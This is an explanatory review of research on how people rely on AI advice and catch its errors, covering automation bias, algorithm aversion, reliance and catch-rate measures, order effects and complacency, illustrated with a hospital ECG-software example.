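# How Human Reliance on AI Advice Varies, and What That Means for Catching AI Errors

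## What reliance on AI advice means and how it is measured

Reliance on AI advice is the degree to which people act on the answers an AI system gives them. It matters because organisations often count on a person to catch the system's mistakes before they affect a decision.

Suppose a hospital uses software to read electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. For each patient, the software prints either "heart attack" or "no heart attack" above the tracing. A physician looks at both and decides what to enter in the record. This is an example of human oversight, in which a person reviews AI output and can correct or stop it. The physician's review helps mainly when the software is wrong. How much it helps depends on the catch rate, which is the share of the software's errors that the physician detects and corrects.

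A physician's catch rate can change with what the software got right or wrong earlier, how hard the tracing is to read, and how the screen presents the answer. Catch rates also differ from one physician to the next. To study this variation, researchers had to agree on what to count, and they have only partly done so.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance is behaviour, so an observer can record it. Trust is an attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaire items such as "I think I can trust the AI". *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank adviser. A customer who distrusts the adviser may still conclude that the advice is the best option available, and a customer who trusts the adviser in general may turn down a particular recommendation.

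In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on an AI system in a questionnaire also followed its recommendations more often (correlation 0.425). The questionnaire scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the recommendations. A hospital that surveys its physicians about the software will therefore learn something about their reliance, but not enough to predict who will accept a wrong recommendation. Raees and Papangelis (2026) came to a similar view after reviewing 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, noting that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

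### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

A physician can err by following wrong AI advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). Each error has an older research tradition.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself, even when the output is wrong. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea in the 1990s, in research on aircraft cockpits. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the software prints "no heart attack" over an ECG tracing that shows one and the physician moves on. In a commission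 error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when a physician starts treatment on a healthy patient because the printout reads "heart attack".

An early experiment measured both. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes 80 students who flew simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could err and that the gauges never did.

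These students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. The joystick task demanded constant attention, so they may have missed some events more because of workload than because of what they believed about the aid. The aid caused some errors but prevented more. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who did not.

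Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than a human's, often after seeing the algorithm err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In five studies, they asked people to choose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, chose it less often than those who had not, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

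In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) treat over-reliance and under-reliance as opposite forms of badly calibrated trust. They acknowledge that nobody fully understands why both extremes are so common. The same physician could show both, on different days or with different patients.

A hospital wants appropriate reliance, which means that the physician follows the advice when it is right and keeps to their own judgment when it is wrong. This is possible only if the physician can detect some difference between wrong advice and correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues separate systematic errors, which have a pattern someone could learn, from random ones, which have none. If all the software's errors were random, judging case by case would add nothing, so a physician who wanted the most correct diagnoses should always follow the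 software if it was more accurate than they were on average, and never follow it if it was less accurate.

### Answer, advice, answer again

Most experiments in this field follow the same three steps. A participant looks at a case and gives an answer, sees the AI's answer to the same case, and then gives a second answer. Psychologists developed this procedure to study how people use advice from other people. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used it in some form. The participants were laypeople or crowd workers in 20 of the 22, which limits what these experiments can show about professionals.

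In a typical experiment, Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online and showed each of them 16 hotel reviews, some genuine and some fake. Participants classified each review, saw the AI's classification, and then classified the review again, with a bonus of 12 cents for each correct decision. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on exactly half. Otherwise each person would have seen only two or three wrong answers, too few for the researchers to learn much from. This selection made the error rate in the study far higher than the AI's usual rate, and people who keep seeing doubtful advice may grow warier than they would be at work.

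When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which captures how far a person moves from the first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a physician puts a patient's risk of heart disease at 20%, the software gives 40%, and the physician settles on 26%. The weight of advice is the fraction of the gap the physician closed, (26 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.3. A physician who stayed at 20% would score 0, and one who moved to 40% would score 1. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. It also cites a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI moved about 54% of the way. Moving halfway is generally sensible if the adviser means well and reached the estimate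 independently.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. The score is negative when a person moves away from the advice. If the physician had dropped to 15%, for example, it would be −0.25. Many researchers replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which can hide strong reactions. Rosbach and colleagues describe an alternative that stays between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. But it ignores direction, so the physician who dropped to 15% would score 0.17, as if the estimate had moved slightly towards the advice. Neither version accounts for whether the advice was good.

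For some tasks, such as drawing a diagram, people usually have no first answer to record before they ask an AI tool for help. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) instead measured reliance by having participants bid for the chance to use an AI tool on a diagram. They earned 50 cents if the tool produced it correctly. A participant who is indifferent to risk and bids 25 cents expects the tool to succeed at least half the time. The bid measures willingness to use the tool, not whether the participant would notice a mistake in the finished diagram.

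### A worked example with 100 cases

The table below uses invented numbers to show the measures for yes-or-no answers. For each of 100 tracings, a physician gives an answer, sees the software's answer, and answers again. The software is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20.

| Physician's first answer | Software's answer | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 55 | 0 |
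| Wrong | Right | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| All cases | | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the advice when their first answer is wrong and the advice is correct. Here that is 15 out of 25 cases, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their first answer when it is correct and the advice is wrong. Here that is 9 out of 12 cases, or 75%. Schemmer and colleagues, who proposed both measures, leave out the other 63 cases. When the physician and the software agree from the start, we can't tell whether the physician relied on the software or on their own reading.

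However, the eight cases in the fourth row matter a great deal for human oversight. In each, the physician misread the tracing and the software made the same mistake, and in seven of them the error went into the record. The catch rate has to include these cases, which makes it 10 out of 20, or 50%, well below the 75% that relative self-reliance might lead a hospital manager to expect.

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, keeps all the cases where the AI's advice was wrong and reports accuracy on them before the advice, accuracy after it, and the difference. The physician in the table gets 12 of the 20 cases right (60%) before the advice and 10 (50%) after it, a loss of 10 percentage points. When there are only two possible answers, accuracy after the advice is the same as the catch rate.

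Liu applied the measure to data from earlier experiments. In one, 244 non-experts judged art with an AI's help, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy from 51.2% to 34.0%. In another, wrong advice lowered the accuracy of 223 participants, who averaged 15 years' experience in dermatology, from 51.0% to 43.9%. The tasks differed as well as the people, so expertise may not explain the smaller drop. Each participant also received only five pieces of wrong advice, so these figures describe groups far better than individuals.

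### Why the first answer matters

The physician's final answer was wrong in 10 of the 20 wrong-advice cases. The physician switched to the wrong advice in three of those and had already made the mistake in the other seven before seeing the software's answer. An auditor without the first column of the table, which shows the physician's initial answers, would attribute all 10 errors to over-reliance. The auditor would also overestimate the effect of correct advice, because the physician ended up agreeing with 70 of the 80 correct printouts but already had the answer in 55 of those cases.

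The distinction affects what a hospital should do. If physicians abandon correct readings when the software disagrees, changing how it presents its output might help. If they could not read those tracings in the first place, that change probably won't help, and they need training or a second reader.

Liu found a case of this confusion in a trip-planning experiment with 258 participants. After wrong advice, accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task, and it varied strongly with how complicated the trip was. Most of that variation was already present in the answers participants gave before seeing the advice. Once Liu accounted for those answers, the statistical evidence that complicated trips make people easier to mislead largely disappeared. Average accuracy fell from 47.3% before the wrong advice to 45.7% after it.

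In everyday work, physicians often see the tracing and the software's printout together, so there is no record of what they thought before seeing the software's answer. Also, no one knows at the time which printouts are wrong. To address the first problem, a hospital needs either a sample of cases in which physicians record their answer before seeing the software's, or a comparison group that works without the software. To address the second, it can use seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases to see whether reviewers catch them.

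### Two reviewers with the same catch rate

Even a well-measured catch rate doesn't reflect how often the reviewer objects to correct answers. Suppose two reviewers each check 100 of the software's answers, 20 of which are wrong. Both object to 10 of the wrong answers, so both have a catch rate of 50%, but Reviewer A also objects to 4 of the 80 correct answers, while Reviewer B objects to 32.

Psychologists describe the difference between reviewers with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong output from right, and the criterion is how much evidence the reviewer needs before objecting. Reviewer A can tell wrong output from right quite well but objects only when fairly sure. Reviewer B can barely tell them apart and catches half the errors by objecting to nearly half of all output.

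The standard calculation uses the catch rate, *H*, and the share of correct answers the reviewer objects to, *F*. The function *z* converts each proportion to a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. Sensitivity is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and the criterion is −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. Reviewer A has a sensitivity of 1.64 and a criterion of 0.82, while reviewer B has a sensitivity of 0.25 and a criterion of 0.13.

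A and B therefore need different help. If A adopted B's criterion of 0.13 and kept the same sensitivity, A would catch about 76% of the errors but would also object to about 14 of the 80 correct answers instead of 4. Urging B to object more would mostly produce extra objections to correct answers. B needs to get better at reading tracings or to have better evidence on the screen.

Few experiments on AI advice report these two quantities directly, but some published figures give an indication of them. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw the AI's classification without an explanation had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. This means that they switched in about 30% of the cases where switching would have corrected them, and in about 28% of the cases where it misled them. They were reluctant to change their minds, and whether the AI was right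 made almost no difference. That is understandable in a task where their own first answers were right only 55.5% of the time. The similar switching rates cast doubt on Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation of the 71.9% figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

Liu reports a similar trade-off between individuals. In the art experiment, the people who best resisted wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct (correlation −0.42). Much of their resistance was therefore to advice in general. The pattern was weaker in dermatology.

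### What the averages leave out

The most quoted figures for automation bias come from medicine. In *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, a doctoral thesis that includes a systematic review, Goddard (2012) looked for cases in which a clinician had the right answer before consulting a computer aid and the wrong one afterwards. Four studies reported how often this happened, with rates of 6%, 7%, 8% and 11% of cases. Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of about 7% among pathology experts using a modern AI system.

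These are shares of all cases, including the many in which the aid was right and could not have misled anyone. The physician in the invented table gave up three correct answers after wrong advice from the software. Those three are 3% of all cases, 15% of the cases with wrong advice, and 25% of the wrong-advice cases in which the physician was right at first. A published rate of 7% would mean that clinicians gave up a correct answer in 35% of wrong-advice cases if the aid erred one time in five, and in 14% if it erred half the time. Goddard notes that the studies rarely stated how accurate the aid was, so nobody can properly convert the published rates into shares of wrong-advice cases.

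Goddard also pooled four experiments, three on electrocardiograms and one on drug infusions, that compared clinicians who received wrong computer advice with a group who worked without it. Clinicians made the error in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with the wrong advice and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that the wrong advice raised the risk of error by 26%, with a plausible range from 11% to 44%. The advice did harm, but clinicians working alone often made the same mistakes. The aids could still be worth having. In the study with the 6% figure, clinicians moved from a wrong diagnosis to a correct one in 12% of cases.

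Most of this evidence predates current AI. Romeo and Conti observe that the earlier reviews dealt with traditional computer aids. A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), measured something closer to a catch rate. Participants did not override the AI in about six in ten cases where its advice was wrong. They overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases when it came without an explanation and in 37.7% when it came with one, a difference well within what chance could produce.

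A hospital cannot predict from either kind of figure what its physicians will do on a particular day. Averages hide differences between people. In the flight experiment, students followed about four of the six wrong instructions on average, but one student followed none and 23% followed all six. Averages also hide changes in one person's reliance over time. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies score reliance one interaction at a time and seldom look at how it develops. Physicians with an average catch rate of 50% might catch eight errors in ten early in a shift and two in ten after a long run of correct printouts. If the software's errors fall late in the shift, far more than half of them will reach the record.

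## How early successes and failures shape later reliance

Suppose a hospital installs new software for reading ECG tracings. One physician's first ten printouts are all correct, while a colleague finds that three of the first ten are wrong. After that, the software is equally accurate for both. If first impressions last, the first physician will miss later errors that the colleague catches.

### How a first impression could last

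A physician judges from the first printouts how often the software is right, and uses that judgment to decide how closely to check later ones. Reading a tracing from scratch takes time and seems wasteful if the software hardly ever errs. But a physician who checks lightly misses the errors that would have corrected the first judgment.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this loop could be. Suppose the software is wrong on 20 of 100 tracings. A physician who reads all 100 independently and accurately finds the 20 errors and estimates the software's accuracy at 80%. A physician who reads only every fourth tracing finds about five errors. If they assume the other 75 printouts were right, they estimate the accuracy at 95%, which seems to justify checking so few.

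Distrust caused by early errors should be easier to correct. A wary physician who reads every tracing keeps seeing how often the software is right, and should gradually become less wary. The wariness is more likely to last if the physician stops looking at the printouts, because they no longer see evidence of the software's accuracy.

In psychology, a primacy effect means that earlier information carries more weight than later information. The rival prediction is a recency effect, in which the latest information carries the most weight. A person who weighed every case equally would show neither effect and end with the same belief regardless of the order of the cases.

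If recent experience counts most (recency), a first impression fades. Suppose two physicians both start out believing that the software is right 80% of the time. After each printout, they move that estimate a fifth of the way towards 100% if the software was right, or towards 0% if it was wrong. Three right printouts take one physician to 90%, and three wrong ones take the other to 41%. If both then see the same seven cases, the gap shrinks from 49 points to about 10, and after 20 shared cases it is below one point. An error late in a shift would also leave their confidence lower at the end of the shift than the same error early on.

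*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) found some support for recency. Its 364 participants acted as military operators looking for security risks or as social media moderators protecting children. Each person saw 14 images with an AI classifier's verdicts. The classifier either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm. The false alarm was severe or mild and came at the beginning, the end or a random point in between. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

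Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe false alarm came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild one did. Timing alone made little difference, with trust averaging 3.11 after an early mistake and 3.01 after a late one. The severe late mistake lowered trust significantly only in the military role. The ratings measure trust rather than reliance, and people who saw the mistake last gave theirs immediately afterwards, before any correct classifications could restore their trust.

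### Ten correct mammograms

In the much-cited *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
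|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists rated between two and three correctly on average, and very experienced ones between five and six. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that the ten correct suggestions shown first served to establish the system's credibility. They may have made the radiologists more willing to accept the suggestions that followed.

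All 27 radiologists began with the same run of correct suggestions, and no group began with wrong or mixed ones, so the study cannot show whether that opening made them more likely to follow the later wrong suggestions. It also compared mammograms that carried wrong suggestions with mammograms that carried correct ones, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 with wrong suggestions the radiologists would have misread on their own. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers.

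*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that radiologists spent less time on each mammogram as the experiment went on. This fits the idea that people check AI advice less over time, but people also get faster at a task with practice.

### Errors first or errors last

To isolate the effect of order, researchers have to vary whether people see an AI's successes or its failures first. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) did this with 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods. A simulated classifier named 19 of the animals correctly and 21 wrongly. Some participants saw all the correct names first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. About half of the 111 participants had at least a year of university coursework in entomology. Participants rated their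 trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

The order in which novices saw the classifier's correct answers and errors made no significant difference to their trust ratings, and they overestimated its accuracy either way. Experts who saw the correct answers first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors arrived. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust and barely raised it, although the classifier then named 19 animals in a row correctly. Only eight of these 27 experts said their trust had increased, and 11 said they did not trust the system at all. One had noticed the improvement but found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous".

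Nourani and colleagues report a large difference between the two groups of experts in average trust over the session. That comparison overstates the case for primacy, because the groups would differ even if each person's trust exactly matched the classifier's accuracy so far. At the eight points where participants rated their trust, that accuracy averages about 80% when the correct answers come first and about 17% when the wrong ones do, though both orders end at 47.5%. The experts' estimates of the classifier's accuracy at the end of the session are better evidence, because they still depended on the order after everyone had seen the same 40 photographs. A final trust questionnaire showed a weaker effect of order across all participants, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

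A later experiment, reported in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), measured mistakes as well as attitudes. In it, 110 students used a working AI system to decide whether kitchen staff were following a list of rules, such as using pineapples on no more than three days a week. The system searched cooking videos for particular actions, ingredients and places. Four rules involved things it recognised well, four involved things it often got wrong, and a ninth checked that the students were paying attention. About half the students started with the rules that suited the system, and the rest started with the rules that exposed its weaknesses.

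Students who saw the AI system's strengths first gave more wrong answers than those who saw its weaknesses first. The effect was modest, with order accounting for about 6% of the variation in errors. However, students who saw the weaknesses first underestimated how well the system recognised the things it was good at.

This is the clearest evidence in any of these experiments that a good start can lead people to make more mistakes. It gives little support to the idea that they check less, because order had no significant effect on how long the students worked or how many searches they ran. Among students who could see the system's explanations, those with the good start reported using them more, so they may have relied on the explanations where others relied on the videos. All the students with the good start also met the difficult rules last, when they may have been tired.

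*When Algorithms Err* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2023) reports two experiments on how people respond to a substantial error by a predictive algorithm. An error soon after people started using the algorithm reduced their reliance on it substantially and persistently, while an error after extended use reduced reliance less and only temporarily. This primacy effect on behaviour contrasts with the recency pattern in Freel and colleagues' trust ratings.

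The timing of the error no longer mattered when people had more control over how they used the algorithm's predictions. Perhaps people who can adjust a doubtful prediction have less reason to give up on the algorithm after one error. Early failure made people rely less on the algorithm, but this doesn't show that early success makes people miss later errors.

### Three sessions in a week

A break between uses of a system might strengthen or weaken the effect of first impressions. *Second Chance for a First Impression* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 people through three sessions held two days apart. In each session, participants searched a housing website twice for the one home out of 12 that met a list of requirements, and earned a 25 pence bonus for each correct choice. They could ask an AI system for a suggestion, look at the details of the home it proposed, and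 then submit that home or keep searching.

The system's advice was either right throughout a session or wrong throughout it. The researchers assigned 24 to 26 people to each of the eight possible sequences of right and wrong sessions. The table shows what people did in the third session, with figures for the first and second search in each cell.

| Advice in the first two sessions | Advice in the third session | Opened the suggestion | Submitted it after opening |
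|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | Wrong | 33%, 29% | 13%, 14% |
| Wrong, right | Wrong | 65%, 62% | 6%, 6% |
| Right, wrong | Wrong | 58%, 54% | 7%, 21% |
| Right, right | Wrong | 76%, 72% | 11%, 11% |
| Wrong, wrong | Right | 63%, 63% | 67%, 73% |
| Wrong, right | Right | 65%, 69% | 53%, 72% |
| Right, wrong | Right | 58%, 58% | 71%, 93% |
| Right, right | Right | 73%, 69% | 84%, 89% |

Two sessions of good advice did not make people noticeably more likely to accept bad advice afterwards. When the advice turned bad, those who opened a suggestion submitted it 11% of the time, compared with 13% or 14% for people whose advice had been wrong all along. Each percentage represents only one or two people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. But participants could compare the proposed home with the requirements, and most evidently did.

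Earlier sessions seem to have had more influence on whether people asked for advice at all. Only about three in ten people who had received nothing but wrong advice were still opening suggestions in the third session. Even this result is shaky, because another group had also received only wrong advice up to that session, and 63% of them opened its first suggestion. Differences between groups of about 25 people can easily arise by chance. In the study's first search, before anyone had seen any advice, the share who opened a suggestion already ranged from 54% to 85% across the eight groups.

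Tolmeijer and colleagues based their main conclusions on a trust questionnaire given at the end of each session. Among people who received only one session of right advice, average trust across sessions was higher when that session came first than when it came last. As with the insect photographs, people would show the same pattern if their trust simply followed the AI's success rate so far, because an early success would raise that rate in later sessions too. Among people who received two sessions of right advice and one of wrong advice, order made no significant difference. Those who received the wrong advice first regained trust after the second session and gained more after the third, so the bad first impression did not last.

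### Two larger tests

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States. Each worker reviewed ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for a particular year and category of emissions, "according to the AI", and the worker marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote these suggestions, imitating errors that language models had made on the same kind of task.

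All workers saw the same three tables first, followed by the other seven in random order. Of the seven later suggestions, four were wrong and three were right. The researchers varied three features independently, which produced eight groups:

- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Workers who marked a suggestion incorrect either had to enter the correct value or did not.
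- Workers either could or could not win a bonus of 75 pence for being among the most accurate 10%.

The openings differed, but Beck and colleagues scored only the seven later tables, which were the same for everyone. This makes the study a clean test of order.

Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong made no measurable difference to how many of the later wrong ones workers accepted, or to their overall accuracy. Workers who began with three wrong suggestions objected slightly more often to right ones, but the researchers thought this might be due to chance. The results held when the researchers left out workers who had given the same answer for all ten tables, and in regressions that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent.

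The sample was large enough to reveal fairly small effects, and one of the other features produced some. Workers who had to enter the correct value marked fewer suggestions incorrect, missing more of the wrong ones but also objecting to fewer of the right ones. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in the regressions. In the terms used earlier for the two reviewers, the extra work seems to have raised the workers' criterion for objecting without making them much better or worse at telling wrong suggestions from right ones.

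The bonus had no meaningful effect on any measure. It was small, and only one worker in ten could win it, so a larger or more attainable reward might have had an effect. Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any of the three features did.

How often workers caught errors also depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of figures with spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. One correct suggestion was so hard to verify that only 21% of workers accepted it.

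In this experiment, the first three suggestions had only a limited chance to affect later reliance. Four of the seven later suggestions were wrong, so a worker whose first three suggestions were all correct would, on average, see a wrong one within the next two tables, which left a good first impression almost no time to do harm. The software did not record the order of the later tables, so the researchers could not check for an effect that lasted only one or two tables. Workers also spent longer on the first three tables than on the later ones, an average of 71 seconds compared with 48, but they may have been learning the task.

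In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) used longer openings. Across two studies, they showed 713 people blurred photographs in which a fictitious AI system had drawn a box to mark a face. Participants had six seconds to accept the box or drag it to the right place. The researchers measured reliance as the fraction of the system's box that a participant's final box covered.

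In the first study, 359 people each judged 40 photographs. The system was right on 60% of them in every group. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third.

A small primacy effect appeared when the box was wrong and the face was hard to find. The overlap between people's answers and the wrong box was 0.19 among those who had seen the system start badly and 0.24 in both other groups. Half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the correct area, so even perfect corrections would have left an overlap of about 0.125. On easy photographs, the three groups were nearly identical, at 0.13 to 0.15. Overall accuracy and answers to a trust questionnaire were also about the same in all three groups.

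People who saw the system start well relied on its wrong boxes no more than people who saw steady performance. The small effect came entirely from the group that saw it start badly. But that group saw most of the wrong boxes on hard photographs in the first half of the session, when participants may have been fresher.

The other study tested whether people's impression of a system would last after an update. Another 354 people completed two sessions of 40 photographs. In the first session, the system was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the photographs, depending on the group, and participants adjusted to its accuracy, with average overlaps of 0.42, 0.57 and 0.70. The researchers then announced that they were updating the system with users' feedback. After a five-second pause, everyone saw the same second session, in which the system was right 60% of the time.

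The differences in reliance disappeared in the second session. Average overlaps were 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61, and the earlier session had no significant effect. When the system was wrong, participants placed the box slightly more accurately after the best first session (0.70) than after the worst (0.68), but Pesenti and colleagues thought this difference might be noise. They suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a system has changed. That is plausible, but every group heard the announcement, so we can't tell whether the first session's influence would have faded without it.

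### Why the results differ

An early error can change people's beliefs only if they notice it. The insect experts could see when a name was wrong, and the order of the errors changed their trust. The novices mostly could not, so a run of wrong names looked to them much like a run of correct ones. The same may have happened to some of the emissions workers. Participants reviewing the insects, emissions tables and faces had to work out for themselves whether the system had erred. Feedback would reveal errors that people can't detect on their own. A physician who learns from a later blood test that a patient did have a heart attack discovers that the software missed it, even if they could not have found the mistake in the tracing.

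People also rely less on a system's reputation when the case is easy to judge. Anyone who can see that a box has missed a face will move it, whatever they think of the system. When a photograph is heavily blurred, they have less evidence, and their impression of the system from earlier cases can change the decision. This would explain why Pesenti and colleagues found an effect only on hard photographs, and why good advice in earlier sessions did not lead house-hunters to accept homes that failed the requirements. Early successes or failures might likewise matter more to radiologists, whose cases are often ambiguous, but the mammogram study had no comparison group to test this.

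Control over use probably matters in more than one way. In the experiments by Kim, Yang and Zhang, more control removed the effect of timing. But when people are free to ignore a system entirely, as the house-hunters were, a bad start can lead them to miss the evidence that it has improved. A reviewer who has to judge every output keeps seeing that evidence, which may help explain why order had so little effect on the emissions workers.

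The opening run ranged from three suggestions in the emissions experiment to about 20 outputs in the insect and face experiments, and the longer runs had more effect. However, these experiments also differed in task, participants and outcome measure, so length may not be the reason. The outcome measure seems especially important. The strongest order effects were on trust, whereas Beck and colleagues and Pesenti and colleagues measured what people did, in much larger samples, and found almost no order effects.

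Together, the experiments suggest that the order of successes and failures has a small effect on reliance, at least in short tasks where the AI errs often. The evidence that early failures make people more cautious is stronger than the evidence that early successes make them careless. The kitchen experiment supports the worry about early successes, but the effect was modest, and participants did not search less or spend less time on the task. The colleague who found three wrong printouts in the first ten may therefore be a little warier of the software on difficult tracings. There is little reason to expect the physician who saw ten correct printouts to miss many more errors as a result.

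That conclusion may not extend to software that rarely errs. In the experiments where researchers set the system's error rate, later errors were usually frequent, so people who had overestimated the system soon had reason to revise their opinion. A physician using accurate software, however, might see hundreds of correct printouts before the first wrong one.

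## What long runs of correct output and sudden drops in accuracy do to checking

When software rarely errs, a reviewer can check its output for days without finding a mistake. Suppose a hospital's ECG software is right on 99 tracings in 100, and a physician reviews 40 tracings a day. The physician will see about two errors in a five-day week. Between errors, the physician might check less because other work is more pressing, because they have come to expect correct output, or because they are tired. If the software then gets worse, perhaps after an update, the physician has to notice the change and start checking properly again.

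### Complacency under steady reliability

In research on automation, complacency means monitoring a system less closely than its failures warrant, usually because it has worked well so far. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In the study, 40 people each flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, so participants had to watch for malfunctions too.

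For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting the malfunctions it missed than those with the changing one.

This experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, and some of the steady routines were consistently poor, so it doesn't prove that accurate automation makes operators careless, although people often cite it as proof of that. Perhaps people have a reason to reconsider how closely they watch a routine only when its reliability changes.

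Complacency also depended on having other tasks to do. Participants missed the routine's failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. By the same logic, a physician with a full waiting room may be less alert when reviewing printouts than one who has no other work.

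*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review of this research, concludes that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice does not prevent it. The review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of where people direct their attention. A two-hour simulator session cannot reproduce a system that fails once a month, so the best evidence on very rare errors comes from a different field.

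### Why people miss rare things

Psychologists study visual search by asking people to find a target among other items, as an airport screener looks for a weapon in a bag. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

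The main reason seems to be that people raise their criterion and need more evidence before reporting a target. Some change of this kind makes sense. If targets are rare, a doubtful shape is probably not a target. For someone who wants to make as many correct decisions as possible, the standard theory gives the best criterion as

best criterion = ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] ÷ sensitivity

where *p* is the share of cases that contain a target and ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies the formula to an imaginary reviewer of software output. The "targets" are the software's errors, and the reviewer's sensitivity is always 2, so their ability to tell wrong output from right never changes.

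| Share of output that is wrong | Best criterion | Errors caught | Correct answers objected to | All decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 2% | 93% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 99% |

As errors become rarer, this reviewer makes more correct decisions overall but catches a smaller share of the errors. A manager who looked only at the last column would see steady improvement.

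The formula holds only if missing an error is as bad as objecting to a correct answer, which is rarely true in a hospital. If a missed error is nine times as bad, the best criterion when 10% of the output is wrong goes back to 0, and the reviewer should again catch 84% of the errors. Whether the low-prevalence effect is a mistake therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to object to a correct answer.

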